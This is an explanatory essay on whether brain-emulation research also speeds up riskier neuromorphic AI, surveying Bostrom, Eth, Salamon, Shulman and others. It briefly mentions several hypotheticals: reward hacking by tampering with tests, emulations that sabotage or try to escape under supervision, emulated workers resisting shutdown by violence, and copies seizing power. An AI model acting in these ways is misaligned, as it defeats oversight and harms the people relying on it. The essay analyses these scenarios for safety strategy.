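# Do the resources for a careful route to AI also enable a reckless one?

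## How one resource can serve two routes to AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making an artificial mind by copying a particular person's brain into software. Nobody has done it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the procedure in an article for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze a brain or turn it glassy, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would then trace the connections between neurons and map them in three dimensions, producing a connectome. Programmers would combine this map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a very large computer. A good enough copy would keep the person's beliefs, desires and personality.

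Brain emulation appeals to people who worry about AI safety because its product would be a person, which is a fairly known quantity. But an emulation programme would have to produce many other things first, and other people could use them. One example is a map of a mouse brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity. Imaging all 70 million neurons would keep 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years and cost $200–300 million. People would then have to check the software's tracing, which would cost a further $7–21 billion. A programme that paid or reduced those costs would produce a detailed wiring diagram of a mammalian brain. Medical researchers would want it, and so might an AI company interested in how brains learn. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) names reverse-engineering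 evolution's solutions to hard computational problems as one use of brain emulation models. It also stresses that modern AI architectures are fundamentally different from brains, despite the similar terminology, so it is unclear how much an AI developer would gain from the data.

In this example, emulation is the careful route, a way of building advanced AI that people favour because they expect to understand its product better or trust it more easily. The company's borrowing is the reckless route, a cruder way of reaching similar capability with less understanding of, or control over, the goals the system ends up with. Both labels describe methods, so even a conscientious laboratory can be on a reckless route. A shared input is anything both routes can use, whether computing power, data, a tool, a trained model or an idea, and spillover is the use of that input on the reckless route. The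 company would be building neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. Bostrom objects in The Conversation that such AI could work before its makers understood why.

People disagree about whether emulation is the careful route. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that it is, because a copied person would keep compassion and other human values, psychologists already know something about screening for antisocial tendencies, and brains tolerate small errors. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists doubts on much the same points. Preserving someone's values might take higher fidelity than preserving their ability to do a job, so the first commercially useful emulations could be capable but not very human. Nobody has much idea how an emulation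 would behave after someone modified it, and humans are often not that nice. Emulation also requires little theory of how thought works, so any trust in it has to rest on the original person and the accuracy of the copy. Someone who wants a mathematical understanding of the system would call a different route careful, and Eth reads Bostrom as leaning, in the end, towards AI designed from scratch.

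### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The usual framework for such choices is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones come first. Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks*, arguing that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could end humanity. People can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps the order, so they should speed up those that reduce other technologies' hazards, such as vaccines and sensors, and delay things like biological weapons for as long as possible.

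That first statement already includes a choice between routes to AI. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help manage nanotechnology's dangers, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. The main possible exception was if it matters that superintelligence comes through "uploading" (emulation), which nanotechnology would make much easier.

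*Superintelligence* has to deal with a stronger objection, that steering is futile because somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented. A forum post titled *Differential technological development* collects the relevant passages. Bostrom gives the premise a name, the technological completion conjecture: unless research effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if that is true, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funding can change all of those. The 2014 principle is therefore about relative speed. (Bostrom also remarks that researchers almost never raise the futility objection when a government proposes to increase their budget.)

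Sandberg's later formulation, in *Differential Technology Development*, is to change the relative timing of technologies to exploit interactions between them that reduce risk. One technology can depend on another, as the telegraph depends on electricity. It can change what another does, as radio made telephones mobile, or replace it, as petroleum products replaced whale oil. A funder who wants telegraphs can pay for electricity, but electricity also powers many other things. Dependence is therefore the difficult relation for anyone choosing between routes to AI, because a resource that one route needs may also support another.

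It is also hard to decide which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. It looks defensive, yet many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely. When Nielsen asked people about brain–computer interfaces, some found them obviously defensive and others obviously offensive. Nielsen also suspects that few people now would count work on superintelligence as protective, although the paper that coined the term "differential technological development" did. The mathematician John von Neumann was even more pessimistic. In a 1955 essay quoted by Nielsen (2024) in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere that "it is never possible to separate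 the lions from the lambs."

Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for a narrower version of this worry, in which two technologies are linked so strongly that developing one tends to bring the other. *Superintelligence 27* gives the example of emulation and neuromorphic AI, since people who try to build emulations may get neuromorphic AI. Eth plots the expected safety of different kinds of AI against their similarity to a human brain and gets a J-shaped curve. Safety falls from AI designed from scratch to neuromorphic AI, which is messier and still lacks human values, and then rises steeply towards emulation. If the curve is right, the safest kind of AI and the least safe draw on much the same science.

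When the two technologies are coupled, a funder who speeds up emulation also speeds up neuromorphic AI. Eth would accept this only where the work raises the chance that emulation comes first and does not raise the chance that neuromorphic AI does. Some invented dates show how demanding that condition is. Suppose neuromorphic AI is 28 years away and emulation is 30. A programme that brings emulation forward by five years and neuromorphic AI by two reverses the order, with emulation arriving in 25 years and neuromorphic AI in 26. If the programme instead brings neuromorphic AI forward by four years, neuromorphic AI still comes first, in 24 years. The programme would then have made the situation worse despite meeting all its scientific goals, because everyone would have four years less to prepare.

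### How help passes from one route to the other

Spillover can happen in three ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because the remedies differ.

The simplest way is for both routes to need the same input, such as computing hardware. Eth lists it as a requirement for emulation, for neuromorphic AI and for AI designed from scratch. A chip maker that expands production to serve emulation laboratories can also sell to everybody else, so the reckless route can benefit even if nothing leaks from those laboratories. Eth presumes that emulation needs more hardware than neuromorphic AI, because it must simulate many details of brain function that a looser imitation can skip. If so, computers will be powerful enough for the reckless route some time before they are powerful enough for the careful one. Neuroscience is a less clear-cut case. Neuromorphic AI needs a better conceptual grasp of the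 brain and emulation needs more knowledge of its details, so a given piece of research could help one much more than the other.

One resource can also serve both routes as a stepping stone, a half-finished product of the careful route that somebody can use as it stands. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay posted on two discussion forums, bases its argument on stepping stones it calls partial brain emulations. These are software that reproduces some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a whole person. They need not talk or think, and a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count. The essay considers it very unlikely that a project would produce no stepping stones, as could happen if 95% of the work went into building a scanner and all the brain data arrived at once afterwards. Bostrom similarly predicted in The Conversation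 that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI first. Unlike a chip, a partial emulation exists only because the careful project made it, so the project could at least try to keep it secret.

Secrecy doesn't prevent the successor case, where the careful route succeeds and somebody uses the finished product to build the risky one. Emulated researchers could think much faster than biological ones, and AI research is an obvious job to give them. Eth expects them to build AI from scratch, because the brain's architecture limits how far an emulation can improve, and a new design could presumably improve further. This arrival of other advanced AI in a world that already has emulations is the second transition. Eth thinks emulated people, especially intelligent and ethical ones, would handle it more safely than biological humans would, but allows that fierce economic competition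 among emulations could push firms to neglect safeguards.

### Emulation, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

Brain emulation is one of three methods that come up repeatedly in arguments about spillover. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines an emulation as software whose parts are meant to correspond to the biological parts of a brain and to affect one another as those do, down to whatever level of detail the builders choose. Building one means recording brain activity, reconstructing the wiring and turning both into a digital model. A connectome, which is a map of how neurons connect, is not an emulation by itself because it leaves out much of how the neurons fire and how their connections change as an animal learns. Researchers are working on animals with simpler brains for now, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts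 a human emulation a few decades away.

Evolutionary search finds designs by generating variants, testing them and keeping the best. To get a program that makes a simulated robot walk, an engineer might create a thousand controllers with random settings, run them all, keep the hundred that travelled furthest, copy those with small random changes, and repeat for many generations. The engineer has to write the test and pay for the computing, but doesn't have to know why the winner works and may not be able to find out. Bostrom objects to the method in The Conversation for this reason, arguing that massive amounts of hardware could, to some extent, replace mathematical insight. A computer large enough to emulate a brain could instead run a very large evolutionary search.

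In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes whatever preceded a high score more likely next time. The system can therefore learn any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour its developers didn't intend. If a coding system is rewarded whenever the tests pass, it may learn to write correct code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. By contrast, developers train a base model only to predict data, mostly human text, before any training by reward. Some people favour base models because nobody has rewarded them for getting results in the world. But a base model is also an excellent starting point for reinforcement learning, and the makers of today's leading language models use it as one.

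### Four views of how serious the problem is

According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, research aimed at emulation does net harm by default because partial results will reach careless developers before anyone completes an emulation. Eth would still pursue emulation, provided the work advances it more than it advances neuromorphic AI, because emulated people would be better placed than anyone else to build what comes next. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion objects to such general arguments and would judge each input by what it enables and what it can teach. The commenter thinks some brain-mapping projects pass this test easily. Others doubt that careless developers need the help. Their case depends on when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence and whether its arrival would make any difference, which are the two questions *Will whole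 brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sets out to answer.

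## The view that partial results reach careless developers first

Supporters of emulation share this worry. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon concluded that the world's prospects were probably better with emulations than without them, but was less sure that anyone could make emulation arrive first. Emulation needs three main inputs: computer hardware, images of brains, and enough computational neuroscience (the study of how neurons process information) to interpret the images. Hardware is hard to speed up. Imaging can be automated, and some laboratories had made progress on that. Neuroscience looked like the probable bottleneck, and a funder could pay for more research on it. But Salamon pointed out that all three inputs "also speed up brain-like AI", and left open which of the two technologies would gain more.

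Eth names only two major requirements for neuromorphic AI, hardware and neuroscience. So a funder who supports neuroscience because it is a bottleneck for emulation is also funding one of the two things neuromorphic AI needs most. Some neuroscience helps either emulation or neuromorphic AI much more than the other, but a programme to explain what brain images mean would presumably help both.

People working on emulation know about this problem. The description of Zanichelli's 2023 workshop talk, *What can AI do for Whole Brain Emulation*, mentions past concerns that the neuroscience behind emulation might make AI more capable without making it safer. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, presents much the same effect as an advantage. It argues that if scaling up current AI costs too much for what it delivers, further progress may depend on insights from the human brain, so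 people should work on emulation now as a hedge. A donor who accepted that argument would be funding the spillover deliberately.

### Why something cruder would probably come first

Bostrom expects neuromorphic AI to arrive before any emulation. He also predicts in The Conversation that an inaccurate emulation, which would give a "distorted human-ish mind", would come before a faithful copy of a person.

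Bostrom puts neuromorphic AI first because its developers might need to know very little about the brain. Neuroscientists already know that the brain is a neural network, that it learns by reinforcement and that it handles perception in a hierarchy. Perhaps they have only a few more basic principles to find. Somebody could then build a working system without most of the biological detail that emulation needs. He compares building AI from borrowed parts of the brain to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers without understanding the subject.

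Eth points out that neurons come in many types and process information inside their cell bodies and branches as well as between cells. They communicate using about 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common signalling chemicals, and can also affect one another through electric fields. Somebody copying a particular person has to find out which of these details matter and reproduce them, but a neuromorphic developer who doesn't understand some part of the brain can write a different algorithm that does the same general job.

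Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, reaches the same conclusion about the order. He thinks anyone trying to emulate a brain would necessarily come to understand its learning algorithms well enough to build brain-like AI, and that somebody would then build it before the emulation was ready. This could happen even if a complete human connectome were already sitting on a hard drive. The emulation might still take years more, because:

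- the natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from the way neurons run them, so engineers would have to translate the person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses;
- engineers may understand most of the brain's algorithms but not all, and only the AI developer can fill the gaps with artificial parts;
- some of what makes a person who they are may lie outside the wiring, for example in which genes are active in each neuron;
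- an adult brain has learned to control a particular body, and may cope badly without it.

None of the four delays to the emulation need hold up the AI. Byrnes still supports mapping brains because of which parts of the brain a map helps to explain.

### How partial results could do net harm

The 2026 forum essay on partial brain emulations argues that emulation research isn't worthwhile, at least by default. The author objects to what happens in the years before an emulation is finished, but not to the finished emulation itself. An emulated person could think quickly, increase their own intelligence and perhaps get humanity out of danger from AI, and the author thinks this would probably justify the risk of giving somebody so much power.

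The argument begins with how brain research advances. Each recording method trades off coverage of the brain, level of detail, sampling rate, noise and cost. Some brain regions are also harder to reach than others, and brain processes can take anywhere from milliseconds to days. Researchers are unlikely to overcome all these difficulties at once, so a project that has solved most of its problems will probably have good models of some aspects of the brain, called partial emulations, and poor models of others.

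The project is still a long way from its goal unless those models capture a lot of what makes brains capable. If they do, AI developers will want them, and will probably be better than the project at finding uses for them, because that is their job and they already have the computers and software. One company, Flourish, already has funding to look for the brain's core algorithm. AI developers also have an easier task than the emulation project because they don't have to keep the result human.

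In a discussion under the essay, one commenter proposes emulating flies, then mice, then perhaps small primates, and checking each emulation carefully before moving on. The commenter considers it very unlikely that an emulated mouse would ever become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran. The author worries instead that while the project was working its way up to humans, another group could take the mouse emulation, make the cortex many times larger and train the result with ordinary machine learning. The mouse emulation would only have to be a useful component. However, the author doesn't show that an enlarged mouse cortex would outperform the networks AI companies already train, and the commenter's careful testing wouldn't settle that question.

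The author therefore concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to emulation would be quite bad, and that the benefit comes only near the end. The percentages are a judgement, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of an emulation is finished. To take some invented numbers, suppose a programme has a 5% chance of completing an emulation in time to be useful, and its partial results do the same harm whether or not it succeeds. For the programme to break even on average, a completed emulation would have to do 20 times as much good as the partial results do harm. With a 50% chance, it would have to do only twice as much. So two people who agree that partial results are dangerous can still disagree about the research if one is more hopeful about finishing it.

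The author cites AI safety research as a precedent. Researchers who avoided ideas that could lead to powerful AI did not work out how to make it safe, the author argues, and those who worked on such ideas in public didn't either, but did speed up AI. AI safety is a different field, though, and neuroscience would be the more direct precedent. The author's impression is that few ideas from neuroscience have passed into AI so far, because neuroscience has made little progress. If that is true, the record of neuroscience can't support the prediction.

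The commenter who would start with flies also doubts that leaks matter much, because AI companies are already improving their systems quickly. The author's better answer is that the usual plan for emulation assumes an emulated person could do something important that the companies' AI can't, such as improving their own intelligence quickly. If so, the project must at some point put that ability into a computer, probably before the copy is fully human. Anyone who expects emulations to save the world by being cleverer than other AI therefore has to explain why nobody else could use that ability first. The answer works less well against people who value emulations mainly because they would trust them, since a partial emulation could leave out what makes them trustworthy. It is also much weaker if *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is right that emulations, even simplified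 ones, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, because then the partial versions probably wouldn't help AI companies much either.

### Filling gaps with machine learning

An emulation project can try to shorten the dangerous period by not measuring everything. It may have no choice, since *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that recording the activity of individual neurons across a human brain will probably never be feasible, for physical and ethical reasons.

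One way to cope is to infer what a part does from how it looks. Holler and colleagues (2021), cited in that survey of the field, combined electrical recordings with electron microscopy and found that the size of a synapse (the junction between two neurons) reliably predicts its strength in one area of the mouse cortex. A project could use such relationships to turn a wiring diagram into a working model. But synaptic strength is only one electrical property, according to the essay. Gene activity and the growth of new branches also change how a neuron behaves over minutes, hours or days, and those changes would be harder to infer from an image.

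The other way is to train the missing parts. The engineers build a model with adjustable settings wherever they lack measurements, and a computer adjusts these until the whole model behaves correctly. Two teams trained fruit-fly models somewhat this way in work from 2024. Lappalainen and colleagues set their model's parameters by training it on a task, and Cowley and colleagues trained theirs on overall functional behaviour.

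This is reasonable neuroscience, but it weakens the case for trusting the copy. People expect an emulation to share human values because it contains the mechanisms that produce those values in humans. But training finds some mechanism that gives the right output, which need not be the human one. Schons, who led the 2025 survey, similarly distinguishes simulation from emulation in an Allen Institute article. A language model simulates a brain in the sense that it can reproduce some human behaviour, but emulation means replicating the architecture that gave rise to the behaviour. Each part that engineers train without regard to biology makes the emulation a little more like the language model.

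The differences could take a while to show. The author imagines a copy that behaves exactly like a person for 30 seconds and then drifts, because it learns from experience in a way no human does. Suppose a trained learning rule makes a connection 0.1% too strong each minute, and the errors compound. Nobody would notice in a 30-second test, but if nothing corrected the error, after a day the connection would be more than four times as strong as it should be.

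Training also tends to favour capability over humanness, because it is much easier to score a system for being useful than for being good or resembling a particular person. A project under pressure to produce something that works would therefore add non-human abilities to the human parts it had managed to copy. The author describes this as a pipeline that turns partial emulations into more capable and less human AI, and the project would have shown AI companies how to build one.

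A commenter wondered whether the errors might be random noise in each neuron's firing, which could average out across billions of neurons. The author expects whole groups of processes to be missing or distorted. Those errors would push in the same direction every time, and might leave the copy unable to form new concepts or to feel dread when it should. Neither had data on a human emulation, because none exists. Both kinds of error are possible, and which one dominates would depend on what the engineers had failed to measure.

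It is also unclear how anyone would know when to stop. Brown, one of the researchers quoted by the McGovern Institute, says there is no scientific consensus on what counts as a "good enough" emulation. The author thinks the standard for human values must be high, since many different features of the brain probably contribute to them, and leaving out just one might produce an emulated person who would be unsafe to run. The author calls the examples in this part of the essay somewhat fanciful, and admits that a better version would use real cases of people whose brain abnormalities led them to treat others in unusual and harmful ways.

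### Possible ways around the problem

A single well-funded project could work in secret and release nothing until it had a working emulation. Byrnes concedes that this could succeed with perfect secrecy and unlimited time. The essay's author doubts that anyone could keep the project secret, because the work would take many years and a human emulation would be by far the most complex thing people had ever made. Staff would leave and take methods with them. Even outsiders who learned only that something had worked would know it was worth trying. According to Schons, only a few hundred researchers work on emulation today, spread across separate academic laboratories, so a secret project would probably have to start by hiring people who are used to publishing.

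Another idea is to copy the brain without understanding it. The project would avoid explaining how any part works, and if the copying failed, it would close without sharing its discoveries. The 2013 paper *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* gives this idea some support. It concludes that the risk of emulation probably depends on the order of the earlier research, and that scanning brains before anyone fully understands them may be safer.

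The author accepts that the plan is coherent. With a scanner that recorded every atom in a brain, and a computer that could simulate them all, nobody would need a theory. Without those machines, the engineers have to decide which details to leave out, and to do that they will build small test emulations and models of single neurons, which are what the plan was meant to avoid. The author admits to asserting this without much argument, but observes that people who think emulation is easier than it looks usually have some simplification in mind. A commenter points out that the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed if it simulates the chip transistor by transistor, and that a programmer has to know what the circuit is for to run the game properly.

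The author's second objection to pure copying would apply even to a perfectly disciplined project. Equipment that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and copying the piece will be possible much sooner. It is harder to say how much a rival could do with the copied piece. Byrnes thinks a static map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned and gives only indirect information about how it learns.

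So perhaps the project could leave out learning on purpose. It would emulate only the fast electrical signals between neurons and ignore the slower chemical and physical changes through which a brain learns. If the slow changes contain the algorithms that AI developers most want, a project that never worked them out would have little to leak.

The copy might behave like the original person for a second or half a minute, but not for ten minutes, let alone ten days, because it could not form new concepts or long-term memories. The author guesses that a person who worked for only one minute would be about as useful as the language models that already exist.

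A commenter suggested running many short-lived copies that pass work to one another, so that together they could make progress on problems no single copy lived long enough to solve. Whether this works depends on how long each copy stays accurate. The author is quite sceptical about copies that last two minutes, and still sceptical at 30 minutes. The scheme starts to look plausible at around five or ten hours, though it might need 100 or even 10,000 times as much computing as having ordinary people do the work. A month would probably be enough, but a person who thinks about a hard problem for a month is learning all the time, so the copy would need the learning mechanisms that the project had left out. This would be the most promising way around the problem if copies lasting a few hours proved useful and engineers could make them without working out how the brain learns, but both conditions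 are guesses for now.

### What would change the conclusion

The author lists several ways the essay could be wrong. Emulation might be fairly easy, or there might be a direct path to it that produces nothing useful along the way. An emulation of electrical activity alone might be useful and simple to make. Partial emulations might also be much harder for AI developers to exploit than the author thinks, which would undermine every step after the first. Nobody can test this last possibility well yet, because existing partial emulations are of small animals or small pieces of tissue.

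The author is also less confident about particular kinds of research than about complete projects. The author is fairly sure that a project that produced a true human emulation would have had dangerous results some time earlier, but it doesn't follow that brain mapping, for example, would be the part that produced them. The author calls the case for mapping brains slightly convincing, and says the essay is mainly about projects that aim at emulation. The essay is therefore of limited help to a funder deciding whether to pay for one microscope or one dataset.

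*Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom finds the case for promoting emulation stronger for someone who expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. A push for emulation could then change which comes first. If AI will arrive decades before emulation regardless, the push can't change the order and only adds partial results.

The author would also consider racing to finish an emulation if another group had already worked out the brain's most dangerous algorithms but not yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have less left to reveal. It would still need to collect the remaining information about a human brain, and the author finds it hard to imagine that information being harmless. But the project might need only a short time to finish, so secrecy would be more realistic.

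## The view that the careful route is worth its side effects

Salamon and Shulman knew that work on emulation would also speed up brain-like AI, but still thought the world would probably be safer with emulations. They expected major change even without emulation. In the talk, Salamon described the present as a temporary state that could turn into any of four lasting ones: human extinction, totalitarianism, an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly designing better AI systems) that people control, or one that they don't.

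If advanced AI is coming anyway, a donor who refuses to fund emulation leaves biological researchers to deal with the risk at their present speed and in their present numbers. Spillover from emulation research may bring advanced AI forward by some years. The case for emulation is that emulated researchers could do more to make AI safe than biological ones would have done with the extra years.

### Why emulated people might handle AI better

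Much of the case for the careful route is that a project could prepare for emulated people in ways that nobody can prepare for a mind of an unknown kind. Salamon argues in the conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that existing psychology could help a project choose whom to scan. The project could also design its institutions in advance, so that emulated staff would have good reasons to follow the rules.

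A project could also test an emulated person more thoroughly than any employer can test a biological one. It could start the same saved copy repeatedly in different situations, then give the person a narrow job in which their behaviour was predictable. In the talk, Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it.

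Emulated people would also speed up along with their computers. Suppose a dangerous AI experiment takes ten hours to go wrong. On computers ten times as fast, it takes one hour, which is all the time a biological supervisor has to notice. An emulated supervisor running on an equally fast computer still experiences ten hours. Salamon thinks this speedup would make later, less human kinds of AI easier to monitor.

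A biological researcher who gets a computer 1,000 times faster can run 1,000 times as many trials for each hour of thought, so trial and error becomes more attractive. An emulated researcher would also think 1,000 times faster, so the number of trials per hour of thought would stay the same. Salamon expects this to favour theoretical understanding over brute force. But that depends on how people divide the computers, since an impatient company could run a few emulations slowly and use the rest of its hardware for evolutionary search.

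Salamon reports that in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI, the "vast majority" of workshop participants believed that emulation would allow a safer transition to artificial general intelligence. The abstract doesn't include a head count, a percentage or the wording of the question. People who chose to attend were also probably not typical of AI researchers or neuroscientists. And a participant could have held this belief and still opposed all funding for emulation, since the funding might produce neuromorphic AI instead.

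### How much a four-year lead is worth

Salamon bases one estimate on the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If the leader in a future arms race had the same lead, and had emulations that ran 1,000 times faster than biological people, it would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. At 100 times human speed, it would have 400 years. Bostrom uses a six-month lead and 100,000 times human speed, which gives 50,000 years.

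But research also involves waiting. Suppose 1% of the work, such as laboratory measurements, can't be sped up. Speeding up the other 99% by 1,000 times makes the whole programme only about 91 times faster, so the four-year lead is equivalent to about 360 years of research at the original speed. If 10% of the work can't be sped up, the lead is equivalent to about 40 years. That is still far better than four, but a project that planned on 4,000 years would have badly overestimated its lead.

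It is also unclear whether anybody could stay sane and well-meaning for centuries. A project could restore people from saved copies whenever they began to change, but a restored copy would remember nothing from after the save. It would have to spend time relearning the later research from notes, and would lose anything its predecessor hadn't written down.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about how suddenly AI would change the world. It includes guest posts by Shulman on emulation. Hanson doubted that the first successful emulation project would have a lead of much more than a year, because there probably aren't many ways to emulate a brain and news of a success would attract enormous investment.

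A one-year lead would still be useful if emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed. However, the emulation project would need that lead over everyone who could build dangerous AI, including people with no interest in emulation. If neuromorphic AI came first, as Bostrom warns it might, the project would have no lead in which to use that speed.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg make a different case for emulation that is hard to combine with Salamon's. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. But slower processors would also slow the emulations, giving them fewer subjective years. They also tentatively recommend open research and free software, assuming people can secure the computers that run emulations. But a project that published everything would have little lead over anyone. So a supporter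 of emulation probably can't hope for both a gradual, open transition and thousands of undisturbed subjective years.

### What else people could do with emulations

Anyone who has fast emulations can use the extra time to build AI instead of making it safe. Salamon called emulation "not a stable state" because if human researchers can design advanced AI, simulated ones can do it faster. Salamon also pointed out that a "Big Brother" could restore people from saved copies to keep their goals as he wanted them, and that a group of copies of one person could take over by economic means or by hacking. Salamon added that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

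In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described a future in which emulations arrive without anybody taking over the world. Once a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. One of them produces a sane, cooperative emulation and works on making it cheaper. Somebody starts selling emulations once they cost less to run than workers in some profession earn. Rivals are close behind, information leaks, and the economy settles into faster growth.

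Shulman objected that a firm in this position would have found the cheapest possible source of engineers, namely its own product. It had been making progress with a few thousand people and could now run millions. Shulman described what would happen next with an equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here *s* is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The workforce is therefore *h* × *e* emulated researchers, each of whom adds one researcher-year to *s* per year. As *s* rises, emulations become more efficient, so *e* rises.

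The outcome depends on how quickly *e* grows relative to *s*. If *e* grows in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and more hardware shortens them. For example, if a government gave a project ten times as many computers, the project's knowledge would double about every five weeks instead of every year. If *e* grows more slowly than *s*, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *e* grows faster, each takes less time, and progress becomes explosive. Hanson expected the easy improvements to run out quickly. He also argued that anybody with money could invest in research, and that a firm using its own emulations gives up the rent that customers would have paid for them. Shulman replied that a firm with the only affordable design would get far more research for its money than anybody else.

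The same workforce could build other kinds of AI. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine emulations that study relevant work for a subjective century in eight hours, then split into a million copies running 1,000 times faster than people. He questioned whether they would really fail to write a superhuman AI by hand in a month, when they could do about 83 million person-years of work. Hanson's peaceful scenario doesn't address this, because he had assumed that no other form of machine intelligence existed. But he said his experience in AI led him to expect that greatly improving minds would be very hard.

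So the debate doesn't resolve the central worry. If writing AI by hand is feasible but takes a huge amount of skilled labour, emulation supplies that labour. A cautious project could choose not to use emulations to write AI, but that protects people only while no careless group has emulations too.

Shulman also doubted that owners could control emulations without creating a different danger. Suppose Google runs millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, and a new programming language makes her skills obsolete. Copies of somebody else can do the work for less, so the Alices can no longer pay for the computers they run on, and Google is about to switch them off. The Alices might use politics or violence to survive, and many other emulations would have reason to help them because they would expect the same fate. The owners will probably lose their property if they can't control the Alices,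 but if they can make millions of people submit to being killed, somebody could use an equally obedient population to take over the world.

This complicates Salamon's case, because the safeguards that would make emulated researchers dependable would also make them useful to a dictator. Hanson doubted that copies would be so united. He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that a profit-seeking firm would scan people chosen for their sanity and earning power, not for extreme loyalty. If he is right, a safety team of a thousand copies of one trustworthy person would also be less dependable than it sounds. Shulman wanted countries to develop the technology openly and in coordination, backed by treaties and inspections, so that nobody had to trust the leader. That might prevent a seizure of power, but it would also make a long private lead unlikely.

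### Starting with emulations that nobody trusts

All this assumes that the first emulations are accurate copies of carefully chosen people. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers a worse case, in which the first useful emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had gradually altered, often in novel ways, to make them more productive. A company or country that waited for more humanlike emulations could lose an enormous advantage to one that didn't, and the longer the wait, the more likely someone would be to use the early ones.

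Shulman proposes shortening the wait by having the bad emulations help develop good ones, while people watch for sabotage and attempts to escape. A trustworthy team of emulations could work 100 times faster on 100 times the hardware, apart from delays while other programs run. Supervision would reduce that speed-up because the emulations would sometimes have to stop for a human decision, but Shulman argues that the gain could still be large.

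In a hypothetical project, emulations running at 100 times human speed do a year's work in just under four days, and people then spend three weeks checking it before the next stage begins. The year's work takes about 25 days in total, so the project is about 15 times faster than a human team instead of 100 times.

This partly answers the worry that unfinished emulations will only help AI companies, since a careful project could use them too. But a careless rival with the same emulations could skip the checks, and in the invented case it would work almost seven times faster. The careful project would therefore need a lead before it started, and it would need to know what to check. People can compare a model neuron with recordings from a real one, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an unstable emulation had left a subtle flaw in its successor's motives.

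### The second transition

Bostrom expects mature AI to be more powerful than emulation, so even after an accurate emulation of a decent person, humanity would still face a second transition, to AI. It would have to survive two dangerous transitions, rather than the one it would face if AI came first.

*Superintelligence 27* gives Bostrom's reasons for thinking that emulation would make the later transition to AI safer. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so new AI would have less of an advantage over them and be easier for them to control. If they were also cleverer than most biological people, they would be better at the research. The group that developed emulation first could also have time to work on AI without much interference. Eth wants emulation to come first for similar reasons.

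Bostrom is less sure, because the arrival of emulation has risks of its own. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from AI is 20% if AI comes first and 10% if emulated people are there to manage it. If the arrival of emulation carries an 8% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 8% plus 10% of the remaining 92%, or about 17%, so emulation has helped. If its arrival carries a 15% risk, the total is 23.5%, and emulation has made the world less safe even though it halved the danger from AI. Nobody has a good way to estimate the real numbers.

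Some people expect the arrival of emulation to be fairly safe because it would be slow. Emulations would need more computing power than efficient AI, so there would be less hardware overhang (existing computers that a new method can use at once). They might also be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. Bostrom thinks it is unclear whether this would slow the change, and the reading-group summary points out an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. A slower change would give people more time to react, but it would also make several competing powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom does not consider an obvious improvement.

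### When promoting emulation looks better

People who think brain emulation should come before AI may still have no reason to speed it up. In a passage from his book excerpted on the web page *brain emulation*, Bostrom says that anyone confident that emulation will come first anyway should not hasten it, because a later arrival gives people more time to learn how to control superintelligence. Extra funding is most useful where it could change which arrives first.

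According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom finds promoting emulation more attractive for people who:

- are pessimistic about humans learning to control AI;
- are less worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world of competing powers;
- expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes;
- want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

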